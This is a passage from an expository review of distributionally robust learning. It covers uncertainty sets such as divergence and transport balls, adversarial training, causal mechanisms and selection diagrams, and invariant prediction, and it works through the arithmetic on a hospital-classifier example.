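# Uncertainty sets for robust learning under adversarial and causal distribution shifts

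## Distribution shift, worst-case risk and causal models

Standard machine learning theory assumes that a model will be applied to cases from the same probability distribution as the examples it was fitted to. This assumption often fails, which statisticians call distribution shift. For example, when a city hospital fits a model to its own patients and a rural hospital with older patients adopts it, the error rate measured in the city no longer holds. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is one response. The learner (the person or algorithm that picks the model) specifies a set of distributions that might turn up later, called the uncertainty set, and picks the model whose worst average loss over that set is smallest. Researchers have defined the set as a ball around the training distribution, as the distributions produced by interventions on a causal model, and, more recently, as a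 combination of the two.

### When the average stops holding

P denotes the distribution that produced the training data, and Q denotes a distribution on which the model is later used. A loss function ℓ(θ, V) scores the model with parameters θ on a case V, where V collects all the variables. For a classifier, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is the error rate. The goal of ordinary training is to find a θ with a small expected loss under P, written E_P[ℓ(θ, V)].

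*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) describes a classical guarantee for this. With high probability, the error on future cases stays below the training error plus a term that is small when there is plenty of data relative to the flexibility of the model class. The guarantee requires the future cases to come from P. When they don't, a vision system may, for example, fail to recognise a cow on a beach because the training pictures seldom show cows on beaches.

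A duller example is more useful for computing. Suppose a fixed classifier predicts how patients will fare, and errs on 50% of old patients and 10% of young ones. In the training population 20% of patients are old. Its average error is then

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

We assume for now that the error rates within each age group stay the same across hospitals. If the same classifier, unchanged, is used at a hospital where a share q of the patients is old, its overall error rate is 0.5q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.4q. This is 0.26 with 40% old patients and 0.34 with 60%.

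### The robust risk

If the learner knew q, there would be little left to discuss. Usually the learner knows only that Q lies somewhere in an uncertainty set U, and so takes the worst case over it. The robust risk of a model is

R(θ, U) = sup over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ, V)],

where "sup" (supremum) is the smallest number that no distribution in U exceeds; reading it as "maximum" does no harm here. DRO chooses the θ with the smallest R(θ, U). Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, describe this as a game between two players: one picks θ to make the expected loss small, and the other looks for the worst Q that U allows.

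The idea is older than its use in machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They call the uncertainty set an "ambiguity set". Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that two extreme choices of the set recover older methods. A set that holds only the true distribution gives ordinary stochastic optimisation, which minimises an average, while one that holds every distribution on the possible outcomes gives robust optimisation, which guards against the single worst outcome. The second choice would be useless for the classifier above. That classifier, like any other that ever errs, would have a robust risk of 1, because the set includes a distribution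 that puts all its mass on patients whom the classifier gets wrong.

Between these extremes, enlarging the set never lowers the robust risk. If U is contained in a larger set U′, then every Q in U is also in U′, so R(θ, U) ≤ R(θ, U′) for every θ. The inequality still holds after minimising both sides over θ. A given model's risk at a particular hospital is the same under either set, but R(θ, U′) bounds the risk at more hospitals, so the bound cannot be tighter.

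An uncertainty set that is too large can lead the learner to choose a worse classifier. Suppose a second classifier errs on 30% of patients regardless of age. If U allows at most 40% old patients, the original classifier has a robust risk of 0.26 and the second has 0.30, so the learner keeps the original. If U allows any share up to 100%, the original's robust risk rises to 0.50 and the learner switches to the second. The switch raises the error rate on the training population from 18% to 30%. If no real hospital has more than 40% old patients, the second classifier is also less accurate than the original at every real hospital.

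A set that is too small can instead understate the risk. Suppose U includes only populations with up to 30% old patients. The robust risk is then a reassuring 0.22, but the classifier is wrong for 34% of patients at a hospital where 60% are old. The rival would have been the better choice there, but the calculation could not have shown this because U excludes that hospital's population.

The same trade-off arises in any worst-case optimisation. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, describe it for sets of outcomes rather than of distributions, and note that an overly conservative set can lead a power company to build infrastructure it does not need. The shape of U matters as well as its radius. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, consider shifts that all run in one direction. A ball around P that is wide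 enough to reach the distant test distributions must also include many distributions in every other direction, and the learner becomes more conservative to protect against all of them.

### Reweighting the training data

To evaluate a model on Q without data from Q, the learner needs some link between Q and P. The density ratio w(v) = Q(v)/P(v) supplies one, since

E_Q[ℓ(θ, V)] = E_P[w(V) ℓ(θ, V)].

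This formula weights each training case by how common it is under Q relative to the training distribution, then averages as before. When the share of old patients rises from 20% to 40%, old patients get the weight 0.4/0.2 = 2 and young ones get 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The reweighted error is 0.2 × 2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.26, which equals the error under Q.

The ratio makes sense only if Q puts no probability where P puts none. Mathematicians call this absolute continuity and write Q ≪ P. It is a real restriction. If the training hospital never admits anyone over ninety, no weighting of its records will show how the classifier does on such patients. A set defined by reweighting leaves them out, however large its radius. (Sets that move probability mass to new places, such as transport balls, can escape this restriction.)

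Singh and colleagues also interpret a cap on the density ratio in terms of subpopulations, following earlier work. If w never exceeds 1/α for some proportion α, then P splits into a share α that follows Q and a remainder that follows some other distribution. For example, α = 0.5 allows weights up to 2. Suppose 20 of 100 training patients are old. All 20 of them plus 30 young patients form a group of 50 that is 40% old, which matches the shifted population above, and the remaining 50 patients are all young. Capping the ratio at 2 therefore means seeking good performance on every subpopulation that makes up at least half of the training population.

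### Mechanisms and interventions

The formula 0.1 + 0.4q depends on the assumption that the error rates within each age group stay constant. Causal models let us state when that assumption is reasonable.

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no cycles. The example here comes from Singh and colleagues and has three variables: age (Z), the drug a doctor prescribes (T) and the outcome (Y). Age influences the prescription, and both age and drug influence the outcome. If the graph leaves out no common causes, the joint distribution factorises along the arrows:

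P(Z, T, Y) = P(Z) · P(T | Z) · P(Y | Z, T).

Each factor, called a "mechanism", is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. Here, the mechanisms describe who comes to the hospital, how doctors prescribe, and how bodies respond. Probability theory allows other factorisations of the same distribution, such as one that starts from P(Y) and works backwards to age, but their factors do not correspond to separate processes in the world.

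*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why this matters for shift with the example of altitude, which affects temperature. Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between the countries. The distribution of temperature given altitude should be about the same in both, because the physics is the same. If we instead factorise the joint distribution into temperature and altitude given temperature, neither factor carries over from one country to the other. Schölkopf and colleagues generalise from such examples to the empirical hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually alter only a few mechanisms.

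Changing one mechanism and keeping the others is a soft intervention. On age, it replaces P(Z) by some new distribution ν(Z) and gives

Q(Z, T, Y) = ν(Z) · P(T | Z) · P(Y | Z, T).

The running example relied on this assumption. The classifier's error rate among old patients depends only on which drugs they get and how they respond. Neither factor has changed, so the 50% and 10% error rates stay the same and only q changes. Because age has no causes in the graph, the change in q is a marginal shift. A conditional shift changes how a variable responds to its causes. Suppose a new strain of the disease changes how old patients react to treatment, and the classifier's error rate among them rises from 50% to 80%. The average error then rises from 0.18 to 0.24, even though the age mix is unchanged.

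A hard intervention, unlike a soft one, cuts a variable off from its causes entirely. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives a perfect gene knockout as an example of a hard intervention and gene silencing as an example of a soft one. Both kinds of intervention differ from selecting cases from the data. For example, the patients who received a drug may be older than average, so their outcomes partly reflect their age. Predicting what would happen if every patient received the drug requires averaging P(Y | Z, T) over the ages of the whole population rather than the ages of those who received it.

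### Hidden causes and selection nodes

All of this assumed that the graph leaves out no common causes. Suppose it leaves out the severity of the illness, which affects both what the doctor prescribes and how the patient fares. With this hidden confounding, P(Y | Z, T) mixes the effect of the drug with the severity of the cases that received it. If doctors start to prescribe differently, P(Y | Z, T) can change even though patients respond to the drug as before.

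Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give an example in which whether a trial result applies elsewhere depends on an unmeasured variable. Researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York. They record language skill but not age. Skill is correlated with age but does not affect treatment or outcome, and its distribution differs between the cities. If New Yorkers acquire the skill at a younger age but the cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If skill depends on age in the same way in both cities but New Yorkers are older, the result may need correcting. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from the measured variables alone, so they need to know which mechanism differs.

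Pearl and Bareinboim record that knowledge in a selection diagram, which adds selection nodes to the causal graph. An arrow from a selection node to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between environments. The missing arrows are the substantive assumptions, since each means that a mechanism stays the same. In the age, drug and outcome graph, Singh and colleagues draw a single selection node E with an arrow to age. They therefore assume that doctors prescribe, and patients respond, in the same way everywhere. Attaching a selection node to every variable would avoid such assumptions, but then the environments would share no mechanism and nothing learned in one would carry over to another. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph. Researchers still use it. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across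 Networks under Interference* (2026) adapts it to people in a network, with one selection node for who the people are and one for how they are connected.

A selection node marks where a shift may happen but does not limit its size. If E points at age, the share of old patients could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the classifier in our running example has a robust risk of 0.50. The intersection sets of Singh and colleagues also limit the size of the shift.

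### Two questions for any set

Data from P alone cannot establish whether the uncertainty set contains the shifts that will occur. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) state in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* that generalisation under shift is impossible without further assumptions on the test distribution. They also cite earlier findings that a model trained against one kind of perturbation and tested on another may be about as fragile as a model with no robust training. With hidden confounding, several causal models can fit the same training data but imply different robust risks, so the learner may not even know which risk to minimise.

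In the running example, the worst case is easy to compute because the error increases linearly with q, so the worst case is at the largest q the set allows. With continuous variables, the unknown is an entire distribution. Kuhn and colleagues call the search for the worst distribution "nature's subproblem", and it typically has infinitely many variables. Much of the theory of DRO consists of finding sets for which this search is tractable, meaning solvable in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Causal knowledge can make a set more realistic but its worst case harder to find. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the equations of a causal model to keep unrealistic distributions out of the set, then replaces the resulting constraints with a penalty term to get an efficient algorithm.

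## Balls around the training data, up to 2018

A learner can define an uncertainty set without knowing how the data arose by choosing a distance between distributions and a radius, then including every distribution within that radius of P. Some distances compare the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same cases, while others measure how far cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. The choice of distance determines which shifts the set contains and whether its worst case can be computed.

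### Divergence balls and their duals

An f-divergence measures how uneven the density ratio w = Q/P is. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and set

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w(V))].

If Q equals P, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The function f(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence, which is the variance of the ratio under P. A divergence ball of radius ρ contains every Q ≪ P with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. Finding the worst case means choosing non-negative weights w = dQ/dP that maximize E_P[wℓ], subject to E_P[w] = 1 and E_P[f(w)] ≤ ρ.

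Lagrange multipliers make this manageable even with infinitely many weights. Put a price λ on divergence and a price η on total weight, and the quantity to maximise becomes

λρ + η + E_P[w(ℓ − η) − λf(w)].

The weight of one case no longer constrains the weight of any other, so we can maximise case by case. Each case then contributes λf\*((ℓ − η)/λ), where f\*(s) = sup over t of {st − f(t)} is the convex conjugate of f. Minimising over the two prices gives the robust risk:

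R(θ, U) = inf over λ ≥ 0 and η of E_P[λf\*((ℓ(θ, V) − η)/λ)] + λρ + η.

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, take this dual from earlier work by Ben-Tal and colleagues and by Shapiro. The dual replaces the search over distributions with a search over two numbers, η and λ. If the loss is convex in θ, as in logistic regression, the whole expression is jointly convex in θ, η and λ, so the learner can minimise over all three at once. A neural network's loss is not convex in θ, which makes fitting θ difficult, as in ordinary training. For a fixed θ and n training cases, finding the worst weights is still a finite convex problem.

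For the KL ball, f\*(s) = e^s − 1, and minimising over η leaves

inf over λ of λρ + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)].

The worst-case weight of an example grows exponentially with its loss ℓ, in proportion to exp(ℓ/λ). If the loss has heavy tails, the expectation of exp(ℓ/λ) can be infinite for every λ. Duchi and Namkoong concentrate on divergences for which f grows like t^k with k above 1, which require only that the loss have a finite moment of order k\* = k/(k − 1).

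Such protection requires more data. As k falls towards 1, the ball grows and the robust risk depends on rarer and larger losses, which take more data to estimate. Duchi and Namkoong show that the excess robust risk of the fitted model shrinks like n^(−1/2) for k = 2, up to a logarithmic factor, but only like n^(−1/k\*) once k\* exceeds 2. They also prove that no method can improve on these rates, again up to logarithmic factors. At k = 1.25, where k\* = 5, halving the excess risk takes about 32 times as much data, compared with about four times at k = 2.

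These rates apply when the radius stays fixed as data accumulate. Other papers shrink the radius in proportion to 1/n to get a confidence bound on the risk under P itself. Such a ball shrinks to P, so it gives no protection against a lasting shift.

### The worst-off half

A cap on the density ratio is the simplest case. Let f be 0 for ratios between 0 and 1/α and infinite above that. Then f\*(s) is s/α for positive s and 0 otherwise, the price λ drops out, and the dual becomes

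R(θ, U) = inf over η of η + E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]/α,

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 if not. This quantity is the conditional value at risk, a name that comes from finance.

The formula also has a direct proof. Since the weights have mean 1, E_P[wℓ] = η + E_P[w(ℓ − η)] for any η. Raising w to its cap 1/α wherever ℓ exceeds η, and lowering it to 0 elsewhere, cannot decrease the right-hand side, so the formula is an upper bound. These weights reach the bound when η is the loss that a share α of the population exceeds. (If many cases tie at η, some of them get an intermediate weight.) The robust risk is therefore the average loss over the worst-off share α of the population. It can be computed on a sample by sorting the losses and averaging the largest share α of them.

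Take the classifier from the running example, which errs on 18% of patients, with 0/1 loss and α = 0.5. For η between 0 and 1 the formula gives

η + 0.18(1 − η)/0.5 = 0.36 + 0.64η,

which is smallest at η = 0. A negative η gives 0.36 − η, which is larger. The robust risk is therefore 0.18/0.5 = 0.36.

The same cap of 2 gave an error rate of 0.26 when the weights could depend only on age. In 100 training patients the classifier gets 18 wrong, 10 old and 8 young. The worst half consists of those 18 and any 32 of the others, so its error rate is 0.36. Weights based on age alone cannot select this group, because membership depends on whether the prediction was right. If the 32 are all young, the error rate among the old patients in the group is 100%, up from 50% in training. The ball therefore contains conditional shifts as well as marginal ones. DRO over such a ball is called joint DRO because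 the weights may depend on all variables jointly, whereas in marginal DRO they may depend only on chosen variables.

### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

For classification, using a divergence ball may not change which classifier is best. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that under 0/1 loss the robust risk over a divergence ball ranks any two classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rates, as long as the robust risks stay below 1. Because the 0/1 loss takes only two values, the worst-case reweighting can only shift weight from correct predictions to wrong ones, so the robust risk depends on the classifier only through its error rate.

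In the running example with α = 0.5, the robust risk is twice the error rate, up to a maximum of 1. The original classifier has a robust risk of 0.36 and its rival, which errs on 30% of patients at every age, has a robust risk of 0.60, so the learner keeps the original. A set that allowed any share of old patients made the learner switch to the rival, but no joint divergence ball can do that, whatever its radius. At α = 0.15 both classifiers have a robust risk of 1, so the learner can no longer use it to choose between them.

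Because 0/1 loss is hard to minimise, in practice learners train on a smoother surrogate, such as the logistic loss, and count errors only at the end. Hu and colleagues extend their result to the common surrogates, showing that if the model class contains every function, robust training has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution.

A small example shows why. Suppose all patients look alike, 20% of them relapse, and the model predicts a single relapse probability c under squared loss. Ordinary training gives c = 0.2. With α = 0.5, the share of relapses may rise to 40%, and the robust choice is c = 0.4. For any α below 0.4, it is c = 0.5. Robust training moves the prediction towards one half but never past it, so a doctor who acts only on predictions above one half makes the same decisions as under ordinary training.

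Hu and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for real model classes, which don't contain every function. Any stationary point of robust training (a θ at which the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a "steeper" loss, one that gives more weight to badly predicted cases, as the exponential loss does compared with the logistic. They conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good, since it makes the model sensitive to outliers without making it robust to shift.

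That conclusion goes further than the theorem. In a misspecified model class, which lacks the best possible predictor, training with a steeper loss can produce a different compromise between groups of cases, which may be better for a group that is predicted badly. Duchi and Namkoong report several experiments in which robust training lowered the loss on difficult subpopulations, with moderately worse average performance. The ranking result for 0/1 loss is consistent with this. In the running example, the rival classifier has a lower error rate for old patients, 30% against 50%, but still has the larger risk over the ball. Whether the steeper loss helps depends on what the badly predicted cases are. A patient from a rare group and a patient with a mistyped record can have the same high loss, and a divergence ball raises the weight of both.

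Hu and colleagues agree that the ball can help in regression, where training and testing use the same loss. For classification they propose restricting the weights. The user sorts the training cases into categories and assumes that only the shares of the categories will change. For a χ² ball of moderate radius ρ, the robust risk is then

ordinary risk + √ρ × (standard deviation of the category risks).

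With age as the category, the original classifier has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.32² + 0.8 × 0.08²) = 0.16, so its robust risk is 0.18 + 0.16√ρ. The rival has the same error rate in both groups, so its robust risk stays at 0.30. The learner switches to the rival once ρ exceeds 0.5625, the radius at which the ball allows up to half the patients to be old. The learner can now choose a different classifier because the ball no longer allows weights that single out the errors.

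They compared the three methods on eight data sets, using linear models and a KL ball of radius 0.5. On the "adult" census data, with the class labels as categories, ordinary training gave 15.3% errors on average and 30.4% under the worst change in category shares. The unrestricted ball did no better, with 15.4% and 30.4%, while the restricted ball gave 18.7% and 19.1%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the worst-case error rates were 14.4% for ordinary training, 15.9% for the unrestricted ball and 13.8% for the restricted one. On the "satimage" data, the restricted ball did no better than ordinary training. The test used the same categories and radius as the training, so these numbers measure how well the method works when the guess about the shift is right.

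### Small changes to single inputs

Other researchers came to robustness from a different failure. A change to an image too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. A norm-bounded perturbation formalises this: the attacker may add any u with ‖u‖ ≤ ε to an input, and the learner minimises

E_P[sup over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + u, y)].

Adversarial training is training on inputs that an attack has altered in this way. The fast gradient method, the attack that needs the least computation, takes the single step of length ε that most increases a linear approximation of the loss around x. Projected gradient attacks take many small steps and return to the ε-ball whenever a step leaves it. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) recount Madry and colleagues' observation that all these procedures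 are attempts to minimise the objective above.

The loss of a deep network is generally not concave in u, so a gradient attack can stop at a perturbation that is far from the worst. The loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a network that withstands the attack may fail against a better one. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the exact worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function and easy to handle. But m units have up to 2^m on-off patterns, and the hardness result means that no polynomial-time method can solve the problem in general unless P = NP.

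*Convex relaxation* methods compute an upper bound on the worst case instead of its exact value. They replace the set of outputs that the perturbations can produce with a larger convex set, over which the worst case is computable. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, describes how Kolter and Wong train ReLU classifiers this way. Their guarantee covers every norm-bounded perturbation of the training inputs, but the method may flag harmless inputs as adversarial, because the relaxed set contains outputs that no real perturbation produces.

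### Moving probability mass

Transport distances connect adversarial training, which alters individual inputs, to DRO, which alters the distribution. Let c(z, z′) be the cost of moving one unit of probability from z to z′. The transport distance between P and Q is the smallest average cost of turning P into Q. If c is the p-th power of a distance, the p-th root of this minimum is the p-Wasserstein distance W_p. A transport ball contains every Q within a given transport distance of P.

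As p grows, the longest moves dominate the average. In the limit W_∞ only the longest move counts, however little mass makes it. A W_∞ ball of radius ε therefore contains exactly the distributions that result from moving no point farther than ε. There is no shared budget, so the worst case moves each point to the worst place within its own reach, and the robust risk is the adversarial training objective. Kuhn and colleagues credit this equality to Gao and colleagues, who proved it in 2017 for distributions on finitely many points and later in general. (If the attacker may not touch the labels, the cost of changing a label is infinite.)

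For finite p the points do share a budget, and a price on transport plays the part that the price on divergence played before. Suppose a plan has average cost at most B. For any λ ≥ 0, the expected loss after the move is at most λB plus the expectation of loss minus λ times cost. That expectation is largest when every point goes wherever its own loss minus cost is highest. So the robust risk is at most

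inf over λ ≥ 0 of λB + E_P[sup over z of {ℓ(θ; z) − λc(z, V)}].

Sinha and colleagues use an existing duality theorem to show that equality holds if the loss and the cost are continuous. The search over distributions again reduces to a search over one number, but the expectation now contains a maximisation over z for every training point. This inner maximisation causes most of the computational difficulty with transport balls. Divergence balls avoid it because f\* has a formula.

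### Squared loss, worked through

Squared loss is one of the cases in which everything has a formula. A model predicts y by θx, with θ not zero, and leaves the residual r = y − θx. The attacker may move x to x + u at cost u² and may not change y. The inner problem is to maximise

(r − θu)² − λu² = r² − 2rθu + (θ² − λ)u².

If λ > θ², this is a downward parabola in u that peaks at u = −rθ/(λ − θ²), where its value is r²λ/(λ − θ²). If λ ≤ θ², the attacker gains without limit by moving x farther, so the maximum is infinite, unless λ = θ² and the residual is zero.

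Now take the W₂ ball of radius ρ, so that the average squared move is at most ρ². The robust risk is the infimum over λ > θ² of λρ² + E[r²]λ/(λ − θ²). Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = θ² + |θ|√E[r²]/ρ, and substituting this back gives

(√E[r²] + ρ|θ|)².

With E[r²] = 1, θ = 2 and ρ = 0.1, λ is 24 and the robust risk is 1.2² = 1.44. Each input moves by a tenth of its residual, which makes every residual 20% larger. The formula also shows that a smaller |θ| lowers the robust risk even if it fits the training data slightly worse. Statisticians have long penalised large coefficients for other reasons, but here the penalty follows from the uncertainty set.

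A norm-bounded attacker may move every input by up to 0.1, so the worst-case loss at a single point is (|r| + 0.2)². If all residuals have size 1, the average is again 1.44. If half of the residuals are 0 and the other half have size √2, E[r²] is still 1, but the average is only about 1.32, while the transport ball still gives 1.44. The transport ball gives a higher loss because its budget is shared across points, so the attacker can leave points that the model fits perfectly where they are and move those with large residuals further.

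Replacing W₂ with W₁ gives a very different result. Kuhn and colleagues show that for a convex loss on an unbounded space, the W₁ robust risk is the ordinary risk plus ρ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss (its greatest slope). For the absolute loss |y − θx|, this is E|y − θx| + ρ|θ|. Usually no distribution in the ball attains this risk, but it is approached as a shrinking share of the mass, ρ/Δ, moves an ever larger distance Δ. Squared loss has no greatest slope. Moving a share ρ/Δ by Δ adds roughly θ²Δ² × ρ/Δ = θ²ρΔ to the risk, which grows without bound as Δ increases, so the W₁ robust risk is infinite for every model with θ ≠ 0.

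### A penalty large enough

The condition λ > θ² generalises to smooth losses. Sinha and colleagues assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most L times the distance moved, and that the cost is 1-strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as half the squared distance. If λ is greater than L, the cost term outweighs any upward curvature of the loss, so the inner problem is strongly concave and plain gradient ascent finds its maximum quickly.

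The constant depends on how one writes the cost. For the squared distance, λ > L/2 is enough, because it curves twice as fast as half the squared distance. This matches the worked case, where the second derivative of (y − θx)² in x is 2θ², so L/2 = θ². Their radius also differs from the one above because it bounds the average cost, so the ball with ρ = 0.1 would have radius 0.01 in their notation.

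Sinha and colleagues fix λ in advance and give up control of the radius. Each step of their method draws a training example, moves it by gradient ascent on loss minus λ times cost, and updates θ with the loss at the moved example. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training. The average cost of the moves at the end of training is the achieved radius. The dual bounds the robust risk at this or any other radius, and the bound also holds on fresh data once an error term that shrinks like 1/√n is added. They admit that this term may be too large for security-critical uses, and their plots of the bound leave it out.

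The MNIST experiment used a network with smooth units, and the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. All the methods compared, including ordinary training, reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. The new method was the most robust to small projected gradient attacks, but it was less robust to large ones than other forms of adversarial training. This fits the theory, because a large radius requires a small λ, and below the threshold the method becomes a heuristic like the others. The guarantee doesn't cover ReLU networks at any λ, because they are not smooth.

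### Where the worst case is computable

The inner problem can be tractable if the loss is smooth, or if it is the maximum of finitely many functions, each concave in the uncertain input. In the second case, one maximises each function minus the transport cost separately, which is a concave problem if the cost is convex, and keeps the largest result. *Moment Relaxations for Data-Driven Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that tractability often relies on this second assumption. Without it, even well-structured problems can be intractable. The paper cites a result for problems in which a planner makes a second, corrective decision after the uncertainty resolves. If the loss is the value of that second problem, finding the worst case is NP-hard for every positive radius when p exceeds 1.

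Results since 2025 describe more precisely which problems are tractable. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), tractability depends on the interplay between the loss, the order p and the ground cost. The objective matters too. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) considers losses that are maxima of affine functions, for which ordinary transport-ball DRO is tractable. It then replaces the loss with the regret, which subtracts the loss of the best decision for Q. Evaluating the worst-case regret of a single decision is NP-hard, even for p = 1, because the subtracted term changes with every distribution that the attacker considers.

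For losses with no helpful structure, Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, approximate the supremum. They sample points from a normal distribution around each training point and take a soft maximum, the logarithm of an average of exponentials, over the samples. The smoothed problem is differentiable, and it is convex in the decision if the loss is. Their algorithm needs only gradients of the loss and a routine that minimises linear functions over the feasible decisions, which is enough for routing traffic through a network. But a soft maximum never exceeds the true maximum over the same points, so it can understate the robust risk. Sampling also takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. In their spanning-tree problem with 50 nodes and 350 edges, one full gradient with 100 training points and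 ten samples at each requires about 122 million random numbers, so they use a small batch of the training points at each step.

Some applications need both kinds of protection at once. In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) use recorded trajectories to estimate the region that a physical system can reach. They let an attacker perturb each recording within a norm ball, and they bound how much the guarantee weakens if the distribution of trajectories also shifts within a W₁ ball. The problem stays convex when the region has a simple shape, such as a norm ball or an ellipsoid.

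### Inputs that the training data never showed

Divergence balls are much easier to compute with than transport balls, but only transport balls avoid the limits of reweighting. These limits come from the divergence itself. Suppose P gives some set of inputs the small probability a, and Q gives it b. The set contributes at least a·f(b/a) to the divergence. For KL the leading term is b log(b/a), which goes to infinity as a goes to 0 with b fixed, and χ² behaves in the same way. The restriction is severe around a training sample, where a ball of finite radius contains only reweightings of the recorded cases.

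Total variation, with f(t) = |t − 1|/2, is an exception. Because f grows only linearly, the contribution of the new inputs tends to a finite value, b/2. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a total variation ball can therefore include unseen inputs, although most of the literature excludes them by requiring Q ≪ P. Total variation is also a transport distance, in which every move counts equally, however far it goes. Moving 2% of patients from age 85 to either 95 or 950 gives a distance of 0.02.

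A transport ball that measures distance in years does distinguish between the two. If 2% of the patients at the hospital that never admits anyone over ninety are moved from age 85 to 95, the average change is 0.2 years, so a W₁ ball of that radius contains the result. Unless the learner separately limits the possible ages, the ball also contains a hospital where 0.2% of the patients are a hundred years older than anyone on record. Large changes in the mix of patients require a much larger radius. If old and young patients are about 40 years apart, going from 20% old to 40% old means moving a fifth of the population by 40 years, or 8 years on average. A ball of that radius also contains the hospital with every patient 8 years older.

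The ball also provides no data on the new patients. If the attacker may not change labels, a patient whose age is moved from 85 to 95 keeps the outcome recorded at 85. This is harmless for images, since an 8 with a few slightly altered pixels is still an 8. For age, keeping the outcome means assuming that ten more years make no difference to how the patient fares, and nothing in the training data supports that assumption.

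## Unbounded interventions and prediction from causes, 2015–2020

A transport ball contains the age of a patient older than anyone on record but no information about that patient's outcome. A causal model fills this gap by assuming that patients with the same values of the outcome's direct causes have the same distribution of outcomes wherever they are treated. Every other mechanism can then change by any amount, so the uncertainty set needs no radius. The set is very large, but under squared loss an ordinary regression of the outcome Y on its direct causes has the smallest robust risk.

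### Invariance

Suppose data come from several environments, such as hospitals, each with its own distribution of features X and outcome Y. In every environment Y follows the same equation,

Y = f(direct causes of Y, ε),

where the noise ε is independent of the direct causes and has the same distribution everywhere. The distribution of Y given its direct causes then depends only on f and ε, so it is the same in every environment. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

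An incomplete set of causes generally lacks this property. In the age, drug and outcome example, P(Y | T) averages over the ages of the patients who received drug T, so it changes with the age mix even though P(Y | Z, T) does not.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses invariance to find causes, the reverse of Haavelmo's reasoning from causes to invariance. For every subset of the features, the procedure tests whether a regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same spread of residuals in all environments. It outputs only the features shared by all the subsets that pass.

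If each test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time, the output contains only direct causes with probability at least 95%. The true set of causes passes its test with at least that probability, and when it does, the intersection can contain only features from that set. Errors in the other tests don't affect this guarantee.

However, the procedure may return no causes. This always happens with a single environment, because the empty subset then always passes. For linear models with normal noise, Peters and colleagues prove that a separate intervention on each feature is enough to identify every cause. In some graphs, a single intervention on the right cause is enough. Bühlmann reports an application to 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 measurements of unmodified yeast and 1,479 of strains that each lacked one gene. The procedure found only 8 cause-and-effect pairs, 6 of which matched strong effects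 in the deletion experiments.

### Why the adversary can make other features useless

Features that are not causes can still be good predictors. Suppose a doctor wants to estimate the severity of an infection, Y, from a patient's exposure X and fever F:

Y = X + ε, F = γY + η,

where X, ε and η are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Fever is an effect of the infection, and γ measures how strongly it responds. If γ = 1 at the training hospital, regression on both features gives the prediction (X + F)/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Predicting from exposure alone gives an error of 1.

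Now let γ change. The error of (X + F)/2 becomes

[(1 − γ)² + (2 − γ)² + 1]/4,

which is 1.5 at a hospital that gives everyone a fever-reducing drug before taking their temperature (γ = 0) and 3.5 where fever responds four times as strongly as in training. It grows without limit as γ does. Exposure alone still has an error of 1 everywhere. No other predictor can guarantee less, because at γ = 0 fever is pure noise and the best possible error is 1.

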